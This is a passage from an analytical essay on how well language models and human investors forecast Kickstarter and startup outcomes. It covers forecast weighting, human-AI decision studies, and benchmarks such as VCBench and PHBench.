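The middle row shows what we would expect if Gemini and Expert 3 had made unrelated mistakes. Their rankings would still have agreed to some extent, because each was partly right, and the expected correlation is 0.74 × 0.45 = 0.33. The average would then have scored 0.73, only 0.01 below Gemini alone. Most of the actual drop, from 0.74 to 0.67, comes from mistakes that Gemini and Expert 3 had in common.

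This also explains how GPT-5 Mini could help when Expert 3 didn't. The same formula implies that GPT-5 Mini's ranking correlated with Gemini's at about 0.77, so it was even closer to Gemini's than Expert 3's was. A ranking that similar needs an accuracy of about 0.65 to improve the forecast, and GPT-5 Mini's was 0.71.

### How much weight the investor deserved

Equal weighting treats Expert 3 as being as good a forecaster as Gemini. The best weights for two forecasts on a common scale depend on what each adds to the other. The investor's weight is proportional to r₂ − r₁ × r₁₂ and the model's is proportional to r₁ − r₂ × r₁₂:

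- Expert 3: 0.45 − 0.74 × 0.58 = 0.02
- Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.74 − 0.45 × 0.58 = 0.48

The investor's share is about 4%, and the resulting forecast scores 0.74, the same as Gemini's alone. Adding the investor no longer makes the forecast worse, but it doesn't noticeably improve it either. Because the published figures are rounded, the share could be anywhere from 1% to 8%, and having only 30 projects adds much more uncertainty than the rounding does.

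The drop therefore shows that a forecaster who is much less accurate and makes many of the same mistakes should not get half the weight. It also suggests that Expert 3, working from the same 500-word summaries as Gemini, noticed very little that Gemini missed. It does not show that adding human judgment always makes a forecast worse. An investor who had met the founders or handled the product would have had different information, so they would probably have agreed with Gemini less and could have improved its forecast without being more accurate than Expert 3.

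The result also depends on the choice of model. Averaging Expert 3's ranking with that of a typical model, which scored 0.51, would have given a score of about 0.54 even if the two rankings correlated at 0.58. The average would have beaten the model alone unless the correlation was above 0.77. According to the paper, no pairing of a person with a model helped, but this is hard to reconcile with the low agreement it reports between people and models. The claim is probably that no pairing beat Gemini, which nobody knew would be the best model until the campaigns closed.

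Someone who can't identify the best model in advance might reasonably average all 19. If the models' rankings correlated with one another at 0.6 to 0.7 on average, the combined forecast should have scored between 0.60 and 0.65, which is worse than Gemini but much better than the 0.51 expected from picking one model at random.

One published result doesn't fit the formula. Averaging forecasts on a common scale can't produce a score below the average of their separate scores, which is 0.72 for Gemini, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5, yet the paper reports about 0.69 for the three combined. Rank correlations can depart from the formula a little, but it is strange that adding GPT-5, which scored 0.71 alone, would lower the combined score of the other two from 0.77 to 0.69. The same part of the paper refers to an ensemble of 20 models, although the study had 19, so some of these figures may come from an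 earlier draft, though this is a guess. In any case, the three-model result is not good evidence against combining strong forecasters.

### Learning the weights from past forecasts

The best weights for the tournament's forecasters can be calculated only after the outcomes are known. Anyone combining forecasts has to choose the weights before then, either by weighting every forecaster equally or by using earlier forecasts to estimate how much weight each one should get.

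In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on ForecastBench, a large set of yes-or-no questions about future events that the models answer with probabilities. They sorted 70 AI forecasters into 16 overlapping groups, with more than 1,000 shared questions in each. In each group, they set aside the most accurate forecaster and checked whether any two weaker ones could match or beat it together. They used about half of the questions to learn the weights and the other half to measure accuracy.

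At least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model in 11 of the 16 groups with learned weights, and in eight with equal weights. Of the 1,121 individual pairs, 28.1% did so with learned weights and 6.2% with equal weights. Adding more models made little difference. Combinations of three matched or beat the strongest model in 12 groups, and combinations of four or five did so in 11.

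The count of 11 groups is less impressive than it sounds, because each group had about 70 pairs on average and needed only one to succeed. The researchers chose both the strongest model and the most successful pairs by their scores on the test questions. They describe the comparison as retrospective, and it shows that good pairs exist but not that a user could have picked them beforehand. The 28.1% figure is the better guide to what an arbitrary pair of weaker models can do.

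Peng and colleagues also had advantages that the Kickstarter study lacked. Their groups had at least 500 or so questions for learning each pair of weights, while the whole Kickstarter tournament had 30 projects. Their learned weights didn't have to add up to one, so they could correct a pair of models that generally gave probabilities too high or too low. That improves a probability forecast but doesn't change a ranking, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves the order the same. A control experiment indicated that such corrections can't generally explain the gains, but they may account for some of them.

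So Peng's results don't contradict the tournament's. Equal weighting usually failed in both studies, but Peng had enough past forecasts to learn better weights. Csaszar and colleagues could have learned weights for pairs of models in the main tournament and tested them on the second sample, but not for the investors, who took part only once.

Even well-chosen weights can't add information that neither forecaster has. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) studied a decision-maker who knows how good their own forecasts are but is unsure how good the AI's are. If the AI's errors tend to go in the opposite direction from theirs, a cautious decision-maker can always benefit from giving the AI some weight, as long as its forecasts are at least slightly informative. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the benefit is guaranteed only if the AI is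 good enough, and the decision-maker's forecasts are noisy enough, to make up for the overlap in their errors.

They then compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. Some correlation is inevitable, because an unexpected result makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but at 0.96, combining the forecasts can improve accuracy very little. Asking the model to reason as a contrarian reduced the correlation to 0.50 on ForecastBench and to −0.34 on the experiments. No other instruction made the correlation negative, and even when it was negative, the combined forecast improved only slightly.

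### When the person sees the model's forecast first

There is much more research on people who receive an AI's advice and then decide. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI alone, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

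The researchers compared each combination with whichever partner did better alone. They measured the difference in standard deviations, using a statistic called Hedges' g, which is positive when the combination did better.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better partner, all experiments | −0.23 |
| Combination against the better partner, where people were better | +0.46 |
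| Combination against the better partner, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

Two of the experiments illustrate this. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In the other, which had the same design, people classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore the AI. Thomas Malone, one of the three researchers, made the same point to a general audience in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*.

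The tournament fits this pattern, since Gemini did better than Expert 3 and their average fell between the two. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because the two kinds of study measure different things. Expert 3 never saw Gemini's ranking, so could not trust it too much or too little. The average did worse than Gemini alone because it gave both rankings equal weight. In Vaccaro's experiments, people decided how much weight to give the AI and could change it from case to case. The tournament's average would probably not have qualified for the meta-analysis, which required people and AI to work together and excluded simulations.

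The results also varied enormously between experiments, so −0.54 may not hold in every setting. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of the experiments used simple classification systems from before the current generation of language models. Those systems usually gave a verdict, sometimes with a confidence level or an explanation. An investor today could read Gemini's 300-word comparison of two projects, ask it why it had ignored a competitor, and then get it to revise its forecast or revise their own.

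More recent evidence suggests that a better model doesn't solve the problem by itself. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment in which physicians who could use GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, only slightly higher than the 74% median for physicians without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a similar result for radiologists. An AI tool outperformed about three-quarters of them, yet those who used it did no better on average than those who didn't. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions some weight, but too little. They also forgot that the predictions were based on the same images they had seen, so they treated a matching prediction as independent confirmation. An investor given the same summary as Gemini could easily make this mistake.

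People can also trust an AI too much. In a mammogram study covered by Margondai and colleagues, radiologists were right about 80% of the time when a supposed AI gave correct suggestions, but only 20% to 45% of the time when it gave wrong ones.

Such studies may underestimate what people can learn to do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's meta-analysis. Only ten included a condition in which participants found out the right answers as they went along. In a typical study, people saw about 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback, so they had little chance to discover when the AI was reliable.

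The combinations did somewhat better with feedback (g = 0.12) than without it (g = −0.17), although neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could have caused these gaps. Feedback is still a sensible explanation, because a plausible account of why an app will succeed is useful only to someone who has learned how often such accounts are right.

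Kickstarter would be a good place to test this. A person could forecast a batch of campaigns with Gemini's help, see the totals a few weeks later, and try again with the next batch. After several rounds of this feedback, which nobody in the tournament received, the person might learn to trust Gemini about apps but question it about niche gadgets.

Berger and colleagues also write that statistically combining independent human and AI judgments reliably beats either one alone. That seems to contradict the tournament, where roughly this method produced a loss. The formula for averages explains most of the discrepancy. Statistical combination works when the partners are similarly accurate, when they make different mistakes, or when the weights reflect how good each one is. The average of Gemini and Expert 3 met none of these conditions.

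### Tiebreakers and vetoes

Berger also led a study of a method that keeps the human and AI judgments independent without averaging them. In the "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and an AI each decide separately. If they agree, the decision stands. If not, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides between them.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with the usual one, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. It used more than 41,000 human decisions from ten existing datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The researchers calculated what would have happened if the tree had been applied to every possible pair of people who had judged the same case without AI advice, rather than having people work through it.

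The tiebreaker method was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The difference arose when the person and the AI disagreed, which happened in about a third of cases:

| When the person and the AI disagreed | Share of all cases | Right decision with AI advice | Right decision with a tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The AI was wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

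People who received AI advice mostly stuck to their first opinion. This helped when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right more often. A second person who hadn't committed to an answer sided with the AI much more readily.

These figures also allow a rough comparison with the AI alone. In the 34 disagreements per 100 cases, people with advice would make about 17 or 18 right decisions. The tiebreaker method would make about 21, as would following the AI every time. On average, then, the second person seems to have made up for the accuracy lost when the first overruled the AI, but added little more. In datasets where people with advice were already more accurate than the AI, though, the tiebreaker raised accuracy further.

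The tiebreaker method depends on how accurate the people are. In 16 further comparisons where the AI also explained its advice, the method was worse in three. All three involved fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51.1% of the time, barely better than chance.

A similar calculation suggests how the method would have worked on pairs of Kickstarter projects. Gemini alone was correct about 79% of the time. With two people as accurate as Expert 3 serving as first judge and tiebreaker, the final choices would have been correct about 80% of the time. With two typical managers, each correct perhaps 53% of the time, the figure would have fallen to about 67%. These estimates make the unrealistic assumption that all three err independently, but they show how much the procedure's accuracy can depend on the people involved.

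A veto depends even more on one person's ability to tell a model's good choices from its bad ones. Suppose an investor wants to back five projects and takes Gemini's top five, but can strike one out and replace it with the next on the list. Gemini's top five included both the control ring and the vacuum cleaner. Striking out the ring would have lost 41% of the money raised by the true top five, and striking out the vacuum cleaner 37%. Removing one of the weaker picks could have gained at most 12%, if the milling machine had replaced it. Expert 3, who seems to have ranked one of the two big projects around 13th, might well have struck it out.

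That example makes a veto look unusually harmful because two projects raised most of the money and Gemini had picked both. A veto could have helped if the model had missed one of them or picked an obviously fraudulent product. A person who uses the veto only when they know something that wasn't in the summary will do less damage than one who uses it whenever they disagree. The tournament provides no evidence of how often real investors would use a veto in either way.

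Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School raises a further problem with vetoes in the discussion published by Wharton Human AI Research. When an AI is usually right, careful checking rarely finds an error, so employees put less effort into it. The better the AI becomes, the more a firm has to pay to keep people checking properly. An organisation may have other reasons to keep a person in charge, such as accountability, but it can't assume that the person will catch the occasional bad forecast.

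### Two augmentation traps

The phrase "augmentation trap" now has two meanings in research on AI. Csaszar and colleagues use it to mean that a person makes a good model's forecast worse. Two months after they posted their paper, Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, used it to mean that workers who use an AI lose skill and end up worse off.

Caosun and Aral present a mathematical model of a manager who decides how much a worker should use AI. More use raises output immediately but gradually erodes the worker's expertise. Even a manager who foresees this may choose heavy use, because the early gains are worth more to the firm than the later losses. The worker can then end up less productive than before the firm adopted the AI. Caosun and Aral use the word "trap" only for a worse outcome, in which the worker would have been better off over a whole career if the firm had never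 adopted the AI. This can happen when the manager thinks only about the short term or ignores the value the worker's skills would have in other jobs.

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) extends the argument from one worker to a whole organisation. A manager focused on the short term saves on wages, and the organisation later finds that too few of its people have learned the job. The accounts show the savings whether or not people are learning the job, so they can't provide a warning. The paper argues for testing people regularly without AI.

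Both papers rely on theory, and direct evidence of lost skill is still limited. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their hospitals introduced AI assistance, the doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without it, down from 28.4% before. Critics noted that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect this rate, and some other measures of the doctors' performance did not clearly decline.

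The two traps can call for opposite responses from an investment firm. A firm worried about accuracy might tell its investors to leave the ranking of projects to the model, while a firm worried about skill would want them to keep practising. If investors recorded their own rankings before seeing the model's, they would stay in practice, and the firm would collect the independent forecasts it needs to work out how much weight each investor deserves.

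## Whether money raised on Kickstarter stands for startup success

An investment firm that kept its investors' rankings would still have to choose an outcome to check them against. Csaszar and colleagues used the money pledged by each campaign's deadline, which anyone could see on Kickstarter within weeks. A creator might care more about reaching the funding goal, and a backer about receiving the product. An investor wants the company to survive, attract further investment and eventually pay back more than it received. Csaszar and colleagues call Kickstarter fundraising "a meaningful but incomplete proxy" for how a venture performs.

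### Where the outcomes come apart

One app in the tournament lets shoppers scan a barcode to see an animal-welfare grade. It attracted $13,172 in pledges, the tenth-highest total of the 30, but its goal was $25,000, so under Kickstarter's all-or-nothing rule its creator collected nothing. A 3D-printing product and an app for musicians attracted slightly less, $12,869 and $11,165, but their creators collected the money because both goals were $10,000. A forecaster who ranked those two above the barcode app was scored as less accurate.

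Only 11 of the 30 campaigns reached their goals. The other 19 attracted $37,837, about 3% of all pledges, and their creators received none of it. Only one of the 19, the barcode app, ranked above a funded project, so ranking by money received instead of pledges would hardly change the order at the top. It would matter more at the bottom, because in 171 of the 435 pairs (39%) neither creator received anything. Forecasters still score better on the tournament's main measures if they order those pairs correctly by pledges.

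Reaching the goal isn't a good measure on its own either, since creators set their own goals. The creators of a robot carpet cleaner asked for $10,000, almost certainly less than it costs to bring a robot to market. The creator of an app called My Story asked for $250,000 and attracted $808.

A high total can make it harder for a creator to deliver the products. Suppose a creator sells a heater for $200, then discovers each one costs $230 to make. The low price attracts more backers and raises the total, but every extra order adds $30 to the loss. A forecaster who ranked this campaign near the top would predict its fundraising correctly but misjudge how well the company would do.

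Peloton and Oura Ring both raised money on Kickstarter, but these successes don't show how often a successful campaign leads to a successful company. To find out, researchers would have to follow ordinary campaigns for years. They would also have to separate how well the amount raised predicts success from how much the money itself helps, because a company with $400,000 in the bank is more likely to survive than the same company with nothing. Comparing campaigns that just reached their goals with campaigns that just missed would help separate the two.

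Product Hunt, a website where people vote for new products on the day they launch, offers some related evidence. *PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) matched 67,292 launches from 2019 to 2025 with company funding records to see whether each company raised a Series A, typically its first large round of venture capital, within 18 months. Companies did so after 2.22% of the launches that ranked first on their day, compared with 0.51% of those that ranked 11th or lower. Public enthusiasm therefore helps somewhat in predicting later investment, but about 98% of the daily winners didn't raise a Series A within 18 months.

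The Product Hunt figures are also a good reason to doubt that a score of 0.74 on Kickstarter would carry over to venture capital. The highest rates on Product Hunt were for tools that connect one program to another (2.98%), followed by payments, financial technology, meetings and sales, and most of these products are software for businesses. Software does badly on Kickstarter, where ranking gadgets above apps was enough to match the average model. The Product Hunt figures don't compare gadgets with software directly, so they can't show that this rule reverses for venture capital.

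Even for investors, the success rate depends on which outcome is counted. Bissoto (2024), in *Venture Selection Via Machine Learning*, studied 34,902 American funding rounds, of which 7% were followed by a stock market listing, 38% by a sale of the company and 53% by further fundraising. Bissoto does not count a sale as success, because the buyer may be acquiring a thriving company or what is left of a failed one. The success rate also depends on the time limit. *PHBench* allows 18 months for a Series A, while *The Gaining Paths to Investment Success* (2025) allows 12 months from a company's first outside investment. Under a 12-month limit, 29% of the successes in *PHBench* would have counted as failures.

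None of these outcomes reflects the price an investor pays. An excellent company can be a poor investment if other investors' interest has already driven up its price.

### Founders of very large companies

Chen and colleagues' *VCBench*, cited earlier on anonymising founders, uses a much stricter definition of success. A founder succeeds if their latest company was worth more than $500 million when sold or listed, or raised more than $500 million. A founder fails if their company raised between $100,000 and $4 million at the start and then had no sale, listing or substantial further funding within eight years. The data cover 9,000 American founders, of whom 810 (9%) succeeded. The models read only a summary of each founder's career before the company began, with names, places and dates removed.

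Chen and colleagues score the models on precision (P), the share of a model's picks that succeeded, and recall (R), the share of all the successes that it picked. They combine the two in a measure that gives more weight to precision:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

These are five of the nine models in the May 2026 version of the paper, together with a forecaster who picks everyone:

| Forecaster | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
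|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 0.251 |
| o3 | 42.4% | 7.0% | 0.209 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.2% | 59.0% | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 0.162 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 0.118 |
| Picking everyone | 9.0% | 100% | 0.110 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the winner on Kickstarter, came fifth of the nine at predicting which founders would succeed, and GPT-5 came seventh. Their places mostly reflect differences in how readily the models predicted success. Gemini predicted it for roughly 2,800 of the 9,000 founders, and GPT-5 for about 65. Asking the models to rank the founders would have been a fairer test of which could best distinguish those who would succeed from the others.

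The claim that models beat investors comes from comparing hit rates. Among real startups at the earliest stage, 1.9% succeed by this definition. The rate is 3.2% for startups backed by Y Combinator, a well-known accelerator, and 5.6% for those backed by the most prestigious venture capital firms. Because the success rate in their own data is 9%, Chen and colleagues scaled these rates up in proportion, which gives the top firms about 26%, just below GPT-4o's 29%.

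The researchers acknowledge that hit rates don't scale in proportion. If a forecaster's ability to separate successes from failures stays the same, the odds do. The top firms' odds of a success are 5.6 to 94.4, about 3.06 times the odds in the whole population (1.9 to 98.1). Multiplying the odds in *VCBench* (9 to 91) by 3.06 gives the firms a hit rate of about 23%, which slightly widens GPT-4o's lead.

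Other problems with the comparison favour the models. A company sold for $50 million seems to fit neither definition, so the models only had to separate enormous successes from companies that went nowhere, while investors also back many companies in between. The investors never saw these profiles, and they could only choose among founders who approached them and would accept their money. A hit rate also doesn't show how many successes an investor missed. The result is evidence that career histories contain useful information, but it doesn't compare models and investors on the same task.

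The other danger is that the models recognised the founders, whose outcomes had been public for years. Chen and colleagues also tested two models on profiles that hid the founders' names but kept most other details. GPT-4o scored 0.364 on these, up from 0.251 on the fully anonymised profiles, and o3 scored 0.396, up from 0.209. Some of the gain may come from the richer detail, but the researchers suspect that recognition explains more of it. Recognition probably did little to inflate the lower scores, since models without web search could name only about 1% of successful founders from the fully anonymised profiles.

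They are also not hard to match. *When Career Data Runs Out* (Ihlamur, 2026) tests a rule that predicts success for anyone who has already sold a company or taken one public. On the 900 profiles set aside for checking, the rule scored 0.289, against 0.127 for a language model given no examples. The 0.289 overstates the rule's performance, because it depends on only 13 correct picks. On the other 3,600 profiles, the rule was right about 26 of the 106 founders it picked, for a score of about 0.17. Over both groups it would score about 0.20, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

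*Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* (2026) reports a score of 0.246, almost the same as GPT-4o's, for a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. Ihlamur suggests that language models had so little advantage because the written profiles were generated from tables of jobs and degrees, and therefore contain nothing that a statistical method can't get from the tables. (Language-model systems designed for the task do better, and the best that Ihlamur cites scored 0.366.) The Kickstarter summaries described actual products, which gave the models much more information.

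### Predicting the next funding round

In *PHBench*, Ihlamur and colleagues gave three of Google's Gemini models even less to read, just 11 facts about each launch, including the category, the rounded number of votes and the size of the team. They withheld the product's name and description to stop the models from recognising it. The models had to estimate the chance that a launch would be followed by a Series A within 18 months, as only 0.78% were.

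The main measure for comparing rankings was average precision. The calculation starts at the top of a forecaster's list and, at each company that raised a Series A, takes the share of companies so far that had raised one. The score is the average of those shares. A random order scores about 0.008 here. The last column below, which is easier to interpret, gives the share of pairs in the right order, counting only pairs where one company raised a Series A and the other didn't.

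| Forecaster | Average precision | Success ranked above failure |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.044 | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.034 | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.023 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.022 | 70% |

Logistic regression, a basic statistical formula fitted to earlier launches, beat all three models on both measures. But the sample contained only 53 successes, and the confidence intervals for the formula's average precision and Gemini 3 Flash's overlap considerably. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable model, was marginally ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash on average precision and ahead of both other models on pairs, so the results don't clearly support Ihlamur and colleagues' claim that it performed worst.

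The researchers' best combination of statistical methods scored 0.126, more than three times the score of any Gemini model. But they had chosen it from 144 versions using the same 53 successes, and on new data its score fell to 0.037, a far more severe case of the winner's curse than in the Kickstarter tournament. This suggests that language models given a few rounded numbers have no visible advantage over a simple formula. That agrees with a study cited in the survey by Xu and colleagues, in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it.

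Hiding the names still left some hints. The models were given the year and quarter of each launch, so they could draw on information about the 2021 boom in venture funding. A very prominent launch might also be recognisable from its numbers. Lovable, a company in the dataset, came first on its day in late 2024 with 1,477 votes and later raised $200 million.

*Predicting Startup Success Using Large Language Models* (Maarouf, Bakiaj and Feuerriegel, 2026) describes a method that finds the past startups most similar to the one being judged and puts them in a language model's prompt, along with what happened to them. In tests on profiles from Crunchbase, a database of companies and their funding, the method was more accurate than both conventional machine learning and prompts with less carefully chosen examples. About 50 past startups were enough for good results, which matters to a small fund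 that has backed only a few dozen companies.

Because Crunchbase profiles describe real companies with known outcomes, a model might recognise some of them. That could explain part of its lead over conventional methods, which have no such memory. It is less likely to explain the lead over other prompts, since memory should help equally with either set of examples. The method also supplies base rates. If nine of the ten similar apps in the prompt failed, the model doesn't need prior information that apps usually fail.

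### Returns at a real fund

Tang, Carson and colleagues (2026), in *DealsFlow*, come closest to testing what an investor wants to know. They tested an AI system at Sapphire Capital Partners, a British fund manager, on companies the firm had already backed. Two of the four researchers work there. The system reads a startup's pitch, searches the web and the company register, and scores six categories such as the founders and the market. A second call to the same model can then lower the scores but not raise them.

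Among the 142 investments at least three years old, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.45 with each investment's value relative to its cost. The correlation was 0.38 for a language model without the extra checks. In pairs where only one company had been written off, the full system ranked the other company higher 71% of the time.

These correlations are well below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.74 on Kickstarter, but the task was harder in one respect, because the fund's own selection had already removed the obviously weak proposals. Hindsight may have raised the correlations, since the system searched today's web, where successful companies leave more traces than failed ones. It found outside support for 64% of the factual categories at companies that had more than doubled in value, compared with 38% at those written off. A score based only on the amount of outside support had a correlation of 0.22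 with returns, so hindsight could explain some of the system's accuracy, though probably not all of it.

The results can also mislead because companies take time to fail. None of the 73 investments from the previous two years had failed yet, so the year of investment alone predicted write-offs across the whole portfolio about as well as the full system did on the older companies. Most of the returns are also still unrealised, since £371 million of the portfolio's £417 million total value is the manager's latest estimate of what its remaining holdings are worth.

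A prospective test would avoid hindsight but still require waiting for outcomes. To shorten the wait, *YC Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) proposes predicting which startups in a Y Combinator group will look strongest three months later, just before they present to investors. For most of the 196 startups in the first group, however, looking strong meant having many Google mentions. A simple baseline using earlier Google mentions found 14 of the top 20, which mainly shows that startups with a lot of attention tend to keep it. The baseline also found six of the 11 startups that had disclosed figures such as revenue or users, which is more informative but a very small sample. Kickstarter totals at least measure money that people were willing to pay.

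### The sceptics' case

Some strategy scholars would object even to a test that used investors' returns. Felin and Zenger argue that foresight depends on having a theory of cause and effect that other people don't yet hold, and Felin and Matthias Holweg make the same argument in later work. Felin and Zenger wrote in 2018, "Innovative strategies depend more on novel, well-reasoned theories than on well-crunched numbers."

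As Csaszar and colleagues present the argument, the theory has to come before the data because it determines which facts are worth collecting. Some of those facts won't exist until somebody acts on the theory. A model trained on existing text can recombine the ideas in it but can't come up with a theory that would make different facts important. Its forecasts should therefore be worst at turning points, when good foresight is most valuable, and a firm that relies on them will tend to keep its old assumptions.

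Before Airbnb, for example, a forecaster who looked for similar businesses would have found hardly any, and so had little evidence that millions of travellers would pay to sleep in strangers' spare rooms. Someone who believed that reviews and photographs could create enough trust still had a reason to expect it.

The weak point in the sceptics' argument is the step from inventing a theory to judging one. Founders put their theory in the pitch, so an evaluator only has to recognise that it might be right. A model could conceivably do that even if, like most investors, it couldn't have founded Airbnb. The sceptics can answer that recognising a good unconventional theory means knowing when to disregard past cases, and a system trained on past cases may be bad at that. Experiments could settle this question, but the Kickstarter tournament wasn't designed to.

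A different objection goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where the odds can be known, from uncertainty, where there is no basis for calculating them. A new business's success also depends on what its founders and rivals do next, so there may be no stable odds for a model to learn. If so, human forecasters face the same problem. The objection favours people only if they can judge such cases without relying on past frequencies, and it doesn't establish that they can.

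The argument from tacit knowledge is that experienced people know things they can't put into words. An engineer who picks up a prototype may sense that the hinge will break. Everyone in the tournament read the same summaries, and nobody touched a product or met a founder, so the human forecasters' poor results are not evidence against this argument.

Csaszar and colleagues accept much of this. They say their evidence supports the case for AI in one part of strategy, evaluating existing proposals. Kickstarter provides standardised information and quick results, and many consumers decide the outcome together, so the setting may not call for new theories or tacit judgment. But they argue that a system that only reproduced patterns from its training data wouldn't have beaten experienced people on ventures that didn't exist when it was trained.

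That argument is weaker than it sounds, because most of the projects, though new, were familiar kinds of product, such as travel apps. A forecaster who knew only that gadgets had usually raised more than apps would probably have beaten the best investor. The best models did better still, but nobody has shown whether they did so by reasoning about the products or by using more patterns of this sort.

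A proper test of the dispute would need ventures for which past cases are a bad guide. Researchers could collect many new proposals, measure how far each differs from earlier ones, and record forecasts from models and from people who know the field. If the sceptics are right, the models' lead should shrink, and perhaps reverse, as the proposals become more unusual. The tournament had at least one candidate, a line of jewellery that its creators called the first made from cultivated leather. It raised $21,821 and came seventh, but one project is too few to settle the dispute.

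The test would have to be very large. If 2% of unusual ventures succeed, researchers need 2,500 of them to see 50 successes. In *PHBench*, about 50 successes were too few to separate Gemini 3 Flash clearly from a simple formula. Csaszar and colleagues also suggest studying decisions where competitors react or where the result depends on how well the firm carries out its plan, as in an acquisition. Those outcomes would take years to observe, and the models would be out of date by then.

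### What newer models change

The tournament's models all date from 2025 or earlier. More capable models generally forecast better in both Kickstarter samples, so current models would probably do at least as well, though it is harder to say how much better. Extending the main tournament's trend to a model that scores 50% on Humanity's Last Exam gives a rank correlation of about 0.89, but at a score slightly above 60% the trend passes 1, the maximum possible. The gains therefore have to level off, probably well before that point, because a 500-word summary leaves out the price, the video and the creator's existing following.

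Scores on the other tests don't clearly rise with each newer model. GPT-5 scored lower than the older GPT-4o on *VCBench*, and the two Gemini models from 2026 still scored lower than logistic regression on *PHBench*. But GPT-5 scored low largely because it predicted success too rarely, and the Gemini models were given no description of the product. Neither result shows how a newer model would rank Kickstarter summaries.

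Models have also caught up with the best human forecasters in general contests such as the Metaculus Cup. This makes the Kickstarter result less likely to be a fluke of one odd task, and it raises the standard that any human expert would have to meet. But more accurate predictions of pledges don't make a campaign's total a better measure of the company's success.

Repeating the tournament with newer models will require new campaigns. The original paper, online since February 2026, lists all 30 projects and the exact amount each raised, so the training data of any model trained after that date may include the results.

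## How a model's ranking could be used in choosing what to fund

New applications have no results yet, so the results can't be in a model's training data. Csaszar and colleagues recommend using language models for a first pass over more proposals than people have time to read. The advice applies where proposals come in a standard format and the outcome depends mainly on the market, not on what the evaluator does afterwards.

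The study's examples of possible users are scouts for venture capital firms, committees that choose research projects, and corporate teams looking for companies to buy. Corporate takeovers are a poor fit because the result also depends on how well the buyer runs the company. Venture capital fits only partly, since investors also help the companies they fund. A competition that awards prizes and then leaves the winners alone would fit better.

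### Screening 1,000 applications

Suppose a fund receives 1,000 applications and can look closely at 50. The table shows estimates of which applications would reach the shortlist if screeners were as accurate as they were on Kickstarter. The estimates for the leading models use 0.65, the middle of their realistic range.

| Screener | Rank correlation | How many of the best 50 reach the shortlist | Chance that the very best one does |
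|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing lots | 0 | 2 or 3 | 5% |
| Average of the three investors | 0.28 | 7 | 23% |
| Expert 3 | 0.45 | 11 | 44% |
| Average model | 0.51 | 13 | 53% |
| Leading model | 0.65 | 18 | 75% |

These figures assume that forecasts and outcomes follow a bivariate normal distribution, the bell curve for two related quantities. The best of 1,000 applications should then lie about 3.24 standard deviations above the average. A rank correlation of 0.65 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.67, so the model's score for that application would typically be 0.67 × 3.24, or about 2.2 standard deviations above average. The cut-off for the top 50 is 1.64. Because the score varies around 2.2, it would fall below the cut-off, leaving the best application out of the model's top 50, about a quarter of the time.

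The larger gain from using a model's ranking is a better shortlist. The leading model's shortlist contains 18 of the best 50 applications, compared with seven for the average investor. The ranking also saves reading time, but only about one person's working week for 1,000 summaries like those in the tournament, which take about two minutes each. Full applications take much longer to read.

How much a fund loses by missing the best application depends on how unequal the outcomes are. In the tournament, two of the 30 projects raised 69% of all the money. Suppose the fund's stake in the best application would return $100 million, its stakes in the next 49 would return $1 million each, and the rest would return nothing. The leading model's shortlist would be worth about $117 million if it included the best application and about $17 million if it didn't. Over many rounds, the model's shortlists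 would average $92 million, compared with $30 million for the average investor's. But a fund that ran four rounds would probably miss at least one big winner, and it might never find out that it had.

The simplest way to reduce the risk of losing the best application is to keep a longer shortlist. The chance of retaining it rises to about 87% if the model keeps 100 applications, and to about 95% if it keeps 200. One person could read 200 summaries in a day. A model is therefore safer for ruling out the weakest applications than for choosing the final few. These percentages will be too high if, as the sceptics argue, the biggest winners are unusual in ways that make them harder to recognise.

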